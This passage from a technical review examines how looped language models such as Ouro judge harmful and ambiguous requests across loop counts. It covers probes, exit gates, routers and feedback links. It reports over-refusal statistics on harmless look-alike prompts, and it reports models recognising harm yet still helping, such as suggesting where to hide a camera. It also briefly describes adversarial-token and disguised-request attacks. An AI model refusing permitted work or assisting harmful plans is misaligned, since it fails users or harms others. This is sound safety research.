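Ouro may keep its information about safety even though the probe score falls. The model computes its verdict from its final hidden state, so the best possible classifier of that state must be at least as accurate as the verdict. Chen and colleagues used linear probes at a single earlier layer, which could have missed information that moved to another layer or took a form that a linear probe can't detect.

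They also tested whether Ouro can detect what its earlier loops contain. They added a direction representing one of 50 concepts to its hidden state during a chosen loop, then asked whether it detected an inserted thought and what the thought was about. The model became better at identifying the concept only when they inserted it in the last loop. This casts doubt on the idea that each loop examines everything the previous ones produced. However, an inserted direction is artificial, and later loops may remove it while keeping information that the model computed itself.

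### Why the probe trends may differ

The probes' scores rose slightly after the first loop and then stayed level in the tests by Azizi and colleagues, but declined in those by Chen and colleagues. Both groups studied Ouro, so the difference probably comes from what they measured.

Azizi and colleagues classified requests, while Chen and colleagues classified requests together with answers. A pair containing a dangerous request is safe if the answer is a refusal and unsafe if it gives instructions. A probe therefore needs information about how the answer relates to the request, not just alarming words in the request. Later loops could preserve this information less clearly than the request's topic.

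The probes also read different layers. Azizi and colleagues probed the state after each complete loop, while Chen and colleagues probed a layer 80% of the way through the stack (roughly layer 19 of 24 in the smaller models). If later loops use that layer differently, for example to prepare the next word, a probe there could become less accurate even if the state at the end of the loop loses no information.

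Chen and colleagues also ran up to eight loops, although Ouro's later training used four. Without the values, it is hard to tell how much of the decline came after the fourth loop. Azizi and colleagues stopped at four loops and used only 300 prompts for their probes. Their scores were also so close to the maximum that a small decline would be hard to detect.

Separate evidence indicates that Ouro's later loops can become worse at representing a prompt. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro for six loops and tested how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt. The base models predicted best after three or four loops, but the reasoning models did best after one or two on most datasets. Over all six loops, 9.1% of the smaller reasoning model's predictions changed from right to wrong and 7.0% changed from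 wrong to right.

This result resembles the falling probe scores, but a model doesn't need to predict the next word of a question to judge whether the question is harmful. Later loops might discard information that is useful only for prediction. The result still shows that a representation can become worse for one purpose while the model's answers improve.

Olszowiec and colleagues also found that Ouro settled on 76% to 89% of the tokens in its answers in the first loop. Later loops can still have a large effect on refusal, because changing the first few words of an answer can turn a refusal into help. The measurement also kept the earlier words of each answer fixed. A model running only one loop would continue from its own earlier words, so its answer could soon become very different from the full model's.

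### What a high probe score can hide

Later loops may add recognition of harm even when a probe can detect harm after one loop, because the probe may be using features that merely accompany harm in the test prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes on ordinary models exceeded 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

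The probes did much worse when Wang and colleagues changed the data. In one test, the researchers kept the form of harmful requests but replaced the harmful content, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had labelled 99.5% of the original AdvBench requests as harmful, but it gave the same label to about 79% of the harmless rewrites. That fell to 4% after the researchers rephrased the rewrites, so the probe's judgments had depended heavily on phrasing. The probes also labelled 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?".

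When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models did much better, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets. A probe can therefore miss recognition that a model has, as well as suggest recognition that it lacks. The early-layer results of Zhou and colleagues may also suggest recognition that the models lack, because the harmful prompts came from existing test sets and the normal prompts came from other language models.

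Azizi and colleagues used a better mixture of prompts, since many harmless prompts share topics or alarming words with harmful ones. But they trained and tested their probes on prompts from the same sources, and the 100 AdvBench requests had no matched harmless versions. They also didn't compare the probes with a word-counting classifier or report how well the probes work on a new dataset. Without these checks, it is unclear how much of the 0.967 after one loop reflects an understanding of harm.

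Even if the probes do detect harm, when most prompts are clear, a small rise in AUROC can reflect a large improvement on the hard ones. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt that the probe ranks correctly. Suppose that 90% of these pairs are easy, and that the probe ranks 99.7% of them correctly at every loop count. If its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 70% after one loop to 89% after four, the AUROC would rise from 0.967 to 0.986, the same rise that Azizi and colleagues measured in the smaller reasoning model.

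The example doesn't show that this improvement happened. The actual difference is small, and chance could explain much of it, since the score varied by about 0.01 between test groups. The result is compatible with both no improvement in recognition and a large improvement on the hardest tenth of the pairs. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train a probe on one collection of prompts and test it at each loop count on matched pairs from another, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". They could also ask the model to judge the same pairs, to see whether it can use the information the probe finds.

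## Kinds of ambiguous request and what more loops can do for each

Whether extra loops help a model judge a request probably depends on what makes the request ambiguous. Misspelling, odd encoding or a mixture of languages may garble the text. The wording may be a poor guide to harm, as when a harmless request contains alarming words or a harmful one contains none. Or the text may be clear but the harm may depend on the asker's intent, as when someone asks how to get into a locked phone without saying whose it is.

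The comparison with degraded images fits garbled text best. Enough of the text usually survives to determine what it says, and knowledge of words fills in the rest, much as knowledge of objects does in vision. The comparison only partly fits look-alikes such as "How do I kill a Python process?", because nothing is missing from the sentence and the difficulty is in combining its words. It fits unclear intent poorly, because more processing can't add facts about the asker that the input doesn't contain.

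### Garbled text

Ordinary transformers repair many misspellings within a single pass. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models for the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it got right, then inserted random letters or digits into the most important words, producing text like "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly, the 9-billion version 93% and the 27-billion version 95%.

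Tsuji and colleagues then looked for neurons that respond specifically to typos. Switching off the most typo-specific 0.5% of neurons in the smallest model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Switching off the typo-specific neurons also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. The researchers link the typo-specific neurons in the early and late layers to repairs that use neighbouring word pieces, and those in the middle layers to repairs that need wider context.

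This suggests how a second loop could help. If the middle layers work out that "s5wan" means "swan", the early layers at the following words can use the repaired word in a second loop, but not in an ordinary transformer. This is the same timing problem as with "bank" in the fishing example, and a model with more separate layers might solve it too. But size alone doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of several languages, and both small and large models became noticeably less accurate.

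Evidence on whether recurrence helps with damaged or misleading text is indirect. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) placed five misleading tokens before school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 56% to 3.9% for CODI, which is built on a small Llama model and reasons in latent steps, and from 40.7% to 25.3% for the Llama model itself, which wrote out its reasoning. But they chose the tokens using each model's gradients, so the attack resembles an adversarial image more than a typing error. They didn't test looped models or harmful requests.

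*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports the closest test of looped models, which added noise to their hidden states instead of their text. With moderate noise, Ouro still wrote fluently but no longer behaved as trained. The share of answers in which its two reasoning versions wrote out their reasoning fell from at least 98% to between 10% and 36%, and their refusal rates rose to 42% and 82%. With twice the noise, every model that receives its text only once, as Ouro does, produced broken text or fluent text on an unrelated subject. The researchers explain that the noise erases the prompt from the only place that holds it. Huginn receives the text again in every loop, so it at least has a way to recover the prompt. Across the models they tested, the number of loops did not predict robustness.

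Garbled text also makes it easy to mistake blanket refusal for safety, as the character-swapping test on Llama showed. A test of loops therefore needs both harmful and harmless misspelled prompts. If the comparison with vision holds, extra loops should bring the refusal gap on moderately garbled prompts closer to the gap on clean ones, and have no effect when the text is too garbled to recover. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Ouro or Huginn.

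### Look-alikes

A look-alike request can mislead at first reading, as a garden-path sentence does. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", a reader first takes the memo to be what the secretary typed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, wrote slightly more on average for such sentences than for clearer versions. This fits the idea that a misleading first reading calls for more processing, but longer reasoning doesn't show that the model misread the sentence and then corrected itself.

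When a harmless request looks harmful, extra loops could help the model use "Python" and "process" to work out what "kill" means. They could also reinforce the first loop's reading of "kill" as a sign of harm, much as expectation makes people see a hollow mask as a normal face despite the evidence. Refusals of harmless prompts give some idea of which happens.

Azizi and colleagues used their mixture of 200 harmless prompts, half of them from XSTest. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used all 250 safe prompts from XSTest and the 1,319 prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of over 80,000 safe prompts that look harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the released version of Ouro refused at each loop count.

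| Prompts | Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues' mixture | 1.4B base | 40.0 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| | 1.4B reasoning | 17.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| | 2.6B reasoning | 13.3 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| XSTest | 1.4B base | 14.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| | 2.6B base | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1.4B base | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| | 2.6B base | 3.6 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

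On the mixture, the smaller base model's refusals fell from 40% with one loop to 15% with four, and the smaller reasoning model's fell from 17.3% to 4.6%. Nearly all of the drop came with the second loop. Ouro's writing also improves most with that loop, so the drop reflects both better judgment and better fluency. A model that can barely write may apologize where a more fluent one would answer.

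The one-loop figures are also unstable. Only 75 of the smaller reasoning model's 200 answers passed the filter for broken text, and 13 of those 75 were refusals, which gives the 17.3%. When Azizi and colleagues cut answers to equal length, the figure was 23.8%. In their experiment on adding a refusal direction, the same model with one loop refused 49% of harmless prompts before they added the direction.

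OR-Bench-Hard shows the opposite trend. The smaller base model refused about 58 of the 1,319 prompts with two loops and about 133 with four, a rise far too large to be due to chance. Its rise on XSTest, from 19 refusals to 25, could easily be chance. Poor fluency could distort the OR-Bench-Hard figures in the other direction, because Wang and colleagues counted only explicit refusals and describe no filter for broken text. A meaningless answer would then count as not refusing. This might explain the low refusal rates with one loop, but is less likely to explain the rise after two loops, when the model already writes fairly well.

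In tests by Azizi and colleagues, the smaller base model's refusals of plainly harmful prompts rose from 71.6% to 88.7% over the same two loops. The simplest explanation of both results is that later loops make this model more likely to refuse anything alarming, which helps with plainly harmful requests but hurts with harmless look-alikes. This explanation agrees with the evidence that later loops strengthen refusal, but it is the opposite of what the comparison with vision predicts for hard inputs. The reasoning versions might behave differently, since their refusals on the mixture stayed between about 5% and 7% from the second loop on, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them.

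Further training can make over-refusal depend much more on the loop count. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller base model on examples of safe behaviour, applying the training signal only to its output after the fourth loop. It then refused 1.2% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts with four loops, 22% with three and 62.8% with two. An operator who tested the model at four loops and then ran it at two would therefore see far more refusals than in testing.

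Neither the Ouro group nor the Huginn group reports results by loop count for XSTest's matched pairs, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", so it is unknown whether later loops help a model tell the harmless request from the harmful one or make it refuse both more often. The closest tests on harmful requests phrased in innocent words were run on guard models that reason in hidden states, not on Ouro or Huginn.

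### Unclear intent

When harm depends on the asker, even a perfect reader of the text may have to remain uncertain. Suppose that 2% of the people who ask about getting into a locked phone mean harm, and that people who mean harm are three times as likely as the others to use a particular wording. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who uses this wording means harm:

(0.02 × 3) / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.06 / 1.04 ≈ 5.8%

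Of 10,000 askers, 200 mean harm and 9,800 don't. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second use the wording, it comes from 60 people who mean harm and 980 who don't. So 60 of the 1,040 people who use it, or 5.8%, mean harm.

A model's first loop might give too much weight to the word "locked" and, in effect, put the risk at 30%. Later loops could lower that estimate towards 5.8%, or raise one that started too low. But the model would be wrong to become certain either way, however many loops it ran.

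Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the asker's intent, X the text and H the hidden state after any number of loops. The model computes H from X and its fixed weights, so

I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Loops can turn the information in X into a form that the model's output can use, but they can't increase it. Huginn's random starting state doesn't change this, because random numbers reveal nothing about the asker.

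Even with the correct estimate, the model still has to weigh the benefit of helping against the harm. If helping an honest asker does 1 unit of good and helping a harmful one does C units of harm, then helping is worthwhile on average when 0.942 × 1 is greater than 0.058 × C, or when C is below about 16. For a locked phone C might be 5, and for a dangerous pathogen it might be many thousands. More loops might help the model apply this weighing, but developers have to build it into the model through training.

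### Prior knowledge and wider context

One reply is that vision has the same limit. When a picture shows only a bicycle's two wheels, people recognise the bicycle because they know from experience what such wheels usually belong to. Training gives a language model similar knowledge. In the phone example, both the 2% and the factor of three would have to come from training, and a model that had learned them badly would make poor estimates even from a clear sentence.

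This is right, so the kinds of ambiguity differ partly in degree. Prior knowledge resolves a picture or a misspelled word when very few objects or words fit what is left, but it doesn't resolve intent when honest and dishonest people write the same sentence. A factor of three leaves most of the uncertainty in place. If a wording were 1,000 times as likely from people who mean harm, the same calculation would give about a 95% chance that the writer means harm.

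A model can also read the rest of the conversation or ask a question, rather than judge one sentence alone. Suppose an earlier message is 50 times as likely to come from someone who means harm as from an honest person, and that this evidence is independent of the request's wording. The estimated chance that the asker means harm then rises from 5.8% to about 75%. If the asker instead answers a question in a way that is ten times as likely from an honest person, the estimate falls from 5.8% to about 0.6%. People who mean harm can lie, though. If an honest person is only twice as likely to give that answer, the estimate falls only to 3%.

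Loops may be more useful once the user has explained their purpose, because the relevant facts are then in the input and the model has to connect them. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model that has withheld help becomes useful after the user explains a harmless purpose. It cites earlier findings that models often fail to use context even when the user states it explicitly. A looped model could reread the original request in light of the explanation, but it would still need training to ask for one.

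### Benchmarks of unclear intent

Developers and researchers increasingly treat unclear intent as its own category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI training method, grades intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes requests that have both a legitimate and a harmful reading. It counts an answer as unsafe if the content would be harmful under the harmful reading, and it counts a complete refusal as over-refusal. A model can therefore score well without guessing the user's intent, by giving help that is useful for the legitimate purpose but adds little to the harmful one.

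The most controlled of these tests, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), varies the intent and keeps the task the same. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a "dual-use" version of one task, where the dual-use purpose could be either. Each dual-use prompt also has four paraphrases. On average, the 20 models tested answered all five wordings safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, the safety of the answer changed with the wording.

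These changes are mostly errors that better processing could remove. The paraphrases keep the same ambiguity, so a good estimate of intent should barely change between them. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because Uppaal and colleagues ran many of the models at settings that pick words partly at random. Extra loops might reduce the rest by helping the model interpret different wordings the same way.

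Safety also depended on the type of answer. When models replied to dual-use prompts in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% were unsafe. Extra loops wouldn't give a model this strategy if it hadn't learned it in training.

Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model about the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, and whether the right response was full help, limited help or refusal. Some models often chose full help, so they had apparently missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose limited help or refusal, although they had not acted on that judgment in their answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing in assistants that process images as well as text. These assistants refused 50.2% of the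 requests whose harm they had understood and 24.4% of the rest. For instance, a Gemini model correctly identified a plan to record someone secretly but still suggested places to hide the camera.

The 20 models in OpenSafeIntent did not include Ouro or Huginn, and there seems to be no published test of either on requests with unclear intent. Running Ouro on these prompt sets at each loop count would be a straightforward first step. If later loops improve judgment, its answers should vary less between paraphrases and differ more between the benign and malicious versions of a task. But if an honest and a dishonest person send the same dual-use prompt with no other context, Ouro has no basis for treating them differently at any loop count.

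## Models that choose how many loops to run

Extra loops may help with some ambiguous requests and do nothing for others, so it makes little sense to run the same number on every request. An exit rule can stop early on easy inputs and continue on hard ones. Such a rule would make safety judgments more reliable if it ran more loops where they improve the judgment. But developers usually train exit rules to improve text prediction, and Ouro's rule runs almost the same number of loops on harmful prompts as on harmless ones.

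### How an exit rule works

Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) let a recurrent network learn how many updates to make for each input. Training penalised computation time to balance accuracy against speed. The results were quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, and Graves had no automatic way to set it. *PonderNet* (2021) had the network output a probability of stopping at each step, and training mildly favoured stopping early.

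Ouro uses a similar scheme without the preference for early stops. After each loop t, a small exit gate reads the hidden state and outputs λ(t), the chance of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. The overall share of exits at loop t is

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever remains. Suppose the gate gives stop chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, and the model must stop after the fourth:

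- p(1) = 0.1 = 0.10
- p(2) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- p(3) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27
- p(4) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

The average is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.27 + 4 × 0.18 = 2.53 loops.

In use, Ouro adds up the shares after each loop and stops once the total reaches a threshold set by the operator. Here the running totals are 0.10, 0.55, 0.82 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 gives two loops, 0.8 gives three and 0.9 gives four. The operator can therefore reduce the number of loops by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model, but Ouro gives more harmful answers when it runs too few.

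### What the exit gate learns

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the rest of the model to minimise

sum over t of p(t) × E(t) − β × H(p)

where E(t) is the error in predicting the next token after loop t, and H(p) measures how widely the exits are spread across loops. The second term prevents a runaway effect. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate shifts its exits towards them. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, until the model always runs to the end.

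In the second stage, they froze the model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had reduced the prediction error, counting any increase as zero. They converted this improvement, I, into a target probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. No improvement gives 0.44, the lowest possible target, so the gate never learns to be nearly certain of stopping.

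This training works reasonably well on ordinary tasks. With an average of 2.5 loops, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU after the second stage and about 64% without it. For comparison, the smaller base model's scores with two and three fixed loops average 63.6%.

A gate trained on next-token prediction may stop the loops before the model has reached a sound safety judgment. In "How do I kill a Python process?", one loop may be enough to predict the question mark after "process". Another loop would then barely reduce the error, so the gate would learn to stop, even if the model had not yet combined "kill" and "process" into the harmless meaning. The same can happen at the first word of an answer. Both "I can't help" and "I can explain" begin with "I", so a model may give that word a high probability even when refusing and answering are still about equally likely.

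If the training text answers a dangerous question with instructions, predicting those instructions more accurately counts as an improvement. The gate also learns only from the gain in the latest loop, so it may stop after a loop that changed little, even if the next one would have changed the verdict.

### A loop count for each token

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of model in which a router, a small trained component, decides how many loops each token goes through. In one, a router scores the tokens before each loop, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. With a maximum of three loops, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds through the second and one-third through the third, an average of two loops per token. In the other, the router sets each token's loop count at the start, so it can't add loops if a word turns out to be harder to interpret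 than it first seemed.

Stopping one token early can also affect the others. To save memory, one design lets a token in a later loop read only from tokens that are still running. If "kill" stops after its first loop, "process" can't read from it in the second loop. Another design keeps every token's first-loop information available in later loops, but "process" then reads that early version of "kill" even if "kill" has run more loops since.

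Bae and colleagues report that their models had lower prediction error and higher accuracy on general benchmarks than ordinary models or models with a fixed loop count trained with the same amount of computation. They trained the routers together with the rest of the model, so the routers also learned what helps predict text.

### Loop counts as a measure of difficulty

If an exit rule works as intended, a model should run more loops on harder inputs. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested this on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, where more operations mean a harder problem. They trained small models with up to six loops. Some learned an exit gate together with the task, as in Ouro's first stage. Others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on each loop's error.

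For the models without a gate, the researchers added a rule after training that stopped looping once the most likely answer was far enough ahead of the second. The best of these models reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. With the same preference for early exits, the models with learned gates needed 2.8 to 3.6 loops to reach 95%, and none reached 98%. The learned gates tended to stop later on longer expressions, so they had learned to detect difficulty to some extent. The models with gates performed worse because training with the gate made their answers after each loop less accurate.

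A further experiment by Popescu and colleagues supports this explanation. They froze the trained models and fitted new gates, which worked well on a model trained with fixed weights but did not improve one trained with a gate. On Ouro, the best simple rule and the built-in gate performed about equally. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the simple rule was more accurate in five of 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three.

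In vision research, the later recurrent network by Spoerer and others, which stops when it is confident enough, tends to take more steps on pictures that people are slower to recognise. Its confidence is about what the picture shows, which is also what people are judging. Ouro's gate is instead trained on predicting the next token, which may have little to do with whether a request is harmful. A comparable safety test would check whether the model runs more loops on requests that people take longer to judge or disagree about more often.

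### Ouro's exit rule on harmful prompts

Azizi and colleagues ran Ouro's exit rule on the prompts from their main tests. The table shows three threshold settings for each model. For comparison, they estimated the refusal gap for a fixed loop count with the same average computation, interpolating between whole numbers of loops. These figures include answers that their filter for broken text would have removed.

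| Model | Average loops | Extra loops on harmful prompts | Refusal gap, exit rule | Refusal gap, fixed loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base | 1.85 | +0.028 | 0.703 | 0.466 |
| | 2.40 | +0.058 | 0.688 | 0.594 |
| | 3.00 | +0.016 | 0.707 | 0.684 |
| 1.4B reasoning | 2.42 | +0.042 | 0.721 | 0.697 |
| | 2.77 | +0.032 | 0.717 | 0.748 |
| | 3.45 | −0.003 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| 2.6B reasoning | 2.03 | −0.011 | 0.761 | 0.797 |
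| | 2.55 | +0.016 | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| | 3.15 | −0.026 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

The average loop counts for harmful and harmless prompts differed by at most 0.058 loops. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the rule doesn't respond to harmfulness and can't restore the safety lost at low loop counts.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong for the smaller base model. With the exit rule, this model ran 1.85 loops on average and had a refusal gap of 0.703, almost the same as the 0.712 it had with all four loops. With a fixed two loops, the gap was only 0.534. The exit rule showed no such advantage in the two reasoning models.

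The exit rule may help the base model by running more loops on a few important tokens. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) says that Ouro's gate can choose a different loop count for each token. Extra loops at the start of an answer could turn a refusal into help, or the reverse, while barely changing the average loop count. This is a guess, because Azizi and colleagues don't report the loop at which each token exits.

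The test also doesn't show whether the rule responds to difficulty. A plainly harmful request and a plainly harmless one may both be easy to judge, and a good rule would then stop early on both. It would be more useful to compare clear requests with ambiguous ones, such as "How do I stop a Python program?" with "How do I kill a Python process?". Azizi and colleagues included harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, but they don't report loop counts for these separately.

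### The router and the oracle

Azizi and colleagues then simulated two ways of choosing a loop count for each prompt, using answers that Ouro had already given at every count. The first, a router, was given each prompt's label as harmful or harmless, and could use one loop count for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. The second, an oracle, was also given the model's behaviour on each prompt at each count. It chose the lowest count that gave the right behaviour, as long as the average count stayed within a limit. The table shows the refusal gaps for the smaller base model.

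| Average loops allowed | Fixed loops | Router told the label | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.434 | 0.873 |
| 2.0 | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.896 |
| 2.5 | 0.605 | 0.554 | 0.896 |
| 3.0 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.896 |

Knowing the label helped little, and with an allowance of 2.5 loops the router did worse than the fixed policy. This is possible because the fixed policy could mix two and three loops to use the whole allowance, while the router had to use a single whole number of loops for each group.

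The router's one clear gain, at an average of 1.5 loops, apparently came from running more loops on the harmless prompts. This makes sense because the smaller base model refuses many harmless prompts after one loop and far fewer after two. Giving two loops to the 200 harmless prompts and one to the 260 harmful ones would average 1.43, which is within the limit, while the reverse would average 1.57 and exceed it. Both kinds of prompt benefit from a second loop, so a router can't save much computation by stopping early on either.

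The oracle reached a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, compared with 0.712 for the model with all four. So the model must have behaved correctly on some prompts with fewer loops but not with four. The difference of 0.184 corresponds to about 37 to 48 of the 460 prompts, depending on how many were harmful.

No real rule could expect to match the oracle, because the oracle chooses after seeing the results. Suppose that a model behaves correctly on 70% of prompts of each kind at every loop count, and that its successes at different counts are independent. Every fixed count then has a refusal gap of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An oracle that can pick any of four counts fails only when all four fail, which happens on 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of prompts. Its gap is about 0.98, even though no loop count is better than another and there is no pattern that a real rule could use. Ouro's results at different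 counts are surely not independent, so chance inflates its oracle score less than in this example, but still inflates it.

Broken text probably inflates the score further. Meaningless text in reply to a harmless prompt counts as not refusing, so the oracle can stop after one loop and count it as a success, which would also lower its average loop count. Guo and colleagues use a similar oracle in their study of overshooting. It keeps whichever of two successive states gives more support to the correct answer, so it can never do worse than always running the extra loop. Both oracles put an upper limit on the benefit of better choices, but neither shows that a model could make those choices from its hidden state.

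### Training a rule on safety

In their review of earlier work, Azizi and colleagues say that learned halting rules are trained on task performance rather than harm. The exception they name is Li and Harris's SafeDepth, whose router chooses which layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct each token skips, not how many loops to run.

The router first learns to skip layers while keeping the model's text predictions close to those of the full model. Safety training then uses harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. For each one, Li and Harris change the router's decisions at one layer for the whole prompt and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they look for a single token at that layer where changing the decision is enough to make the answer safe. If no single change works, they try combinations. They train the router to prefer the changes that worked and use harmless requests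 to guard against new refusals.

This training reduced both kinds of error. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 46.8% to 30.2%. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 4%. The full model gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, so the training recovered less than half of the safety lost by skipping layers. But the full model also refused 21.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 8.6% for SafeDepth.

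Although SafeDepth skips layers, it did about 35% more computation per response than the full model on these harmful requests, because its answers were about twice as long. Refusals are usually short, so a rule that saves computation on each token can lose that saving if it turns a refusal into a full answer.

The timing of the extra computation also matters. Li and Harris tested FlexiDepth, another layer-skipping version of the same Llama model. It gave unsafe answers to 41.7% of the WildJailbreak requests. Restoring all skipped layers while the model read the prompt cut this to 9.6%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 12% to 27.6%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer reduced unsafe answers to just 36.4%. Restoring them in both phases gave 7.6% unsafe answers and 7.2% false refusals. A looped model may likewise need most of its extra loops while reading the request, and enough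 while answering to avoid needless refusals.

Developers could train a looped model's exit rule in a similar way, by rewarding it for continuing when another loop turns a wrong response into a right one. They would need ambiguous requests with reliable labels, and they would also have to train the rule to stop when another loop makes the response worse. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide. The simple rules that Popescu and colleagues tested use uncertainty about the model's next token, not about harm. Even a good measure of uncertainty about harm would stay high when the asker's intent is unclear, so a rule that continued until that measure was low would use every available loop on the question about the locked phone.

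## Links that carry later-layer information to earlier layers

Feedback links, which run from a later layer to an earlier one, address cases where a model works out an intermediate fact too late for its remaining layers to use it. Most designs date from 2026, and they help most with tasks that require tracking something over many steps. Their developers don't appear to have tested them on harmful requests, so the case for using them in safety judgments rests on results from reasoning tasks.

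### Facts that arrive too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. The researchers decoded hidden states into text and found that Lennon usually appeared in the early layers at the word "Imagine", and Ono in later layers at the last word. The second step therefore relies on later layers, which may not store the fact about Lennon's wife even if earlier layers do.

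To test this idea, they chose questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately. They ran each prompt once and saved a hidden state from a later layer. Then they ran the prompt again, put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue, a method they called back-patching. For example, the state from layer 20 might replace the one at layer 8, so that layers 9 to 20 process it a second time. Across six models, back-patching could repair between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word.

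These are best-case figures, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not practical as it stands, and that written chain of thought would probably work far better. The patched state also passes through more layers, so the extra processing alone might explain some repairs. Lepori and colleagues checked for this in their "bank" experiment by holding the copied state fixed, but back-patching has no such control. The timing evidence is mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the first fact appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

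### Feedback to the same token

The most obvious link would run from a token's layer 20 back to its layer 5. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) points out that this is circular, since layer 20 can't run until layer 5 has finished. To use such a link, the model has to run its layers again, as in back-patching.

Contextual Feedback Loops, the design that Fein-Ashley and colleagues tested on photographs, does this with two formulas:

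z = g(y)

h′(l) = ψ(h(l), z)

Here y is the output of the first pass, and g compresses it into a short list of numbers, z. At each layer l, a small trained adapter ψ merges z with the hidden state h(l). One version of the adapter joins z and h(l) end to end, multiplies the result by a weight matrix that all layers share, applies a nonlinear function and adds a constant specific to the layer.

On a collection of old books, one round of feedback lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 45.1 to 42.3. Further rounds made the predictions slightly worse, as they had with photographs. Perplexity was 42.5 after two rounds and 42.9 after three.

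These results are hard to evaluate. Fein-Ashley and colleagues count the first round as adding almost no computation, which seems inconsistent with recalculating the output. Their method description also doesn't specify whether z can contain information about later words in a text. If it can, the model could have partial access to the words it was supposed to predict.

### Feedback to the next token

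When a model generates text, every layer finishes processing one token before the model starts on the next. A link from a late layer at one token to an early layer at the next therefore creates no circular dependency, and the model can generate text using that link with one pass per token.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, introduced the idea for transformers. Their Feedback Transformer combines all the layers of each token into one memory:

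m(t) = w(0)·h(t, 0) + w(1)·h(t, 1) + … + w(L)·h(t, L)

The weights w are learned and add up to 1. At later tokens, attention in every layer reads these memories, so even the first layer can use what the top layer computed at earlier tokens.

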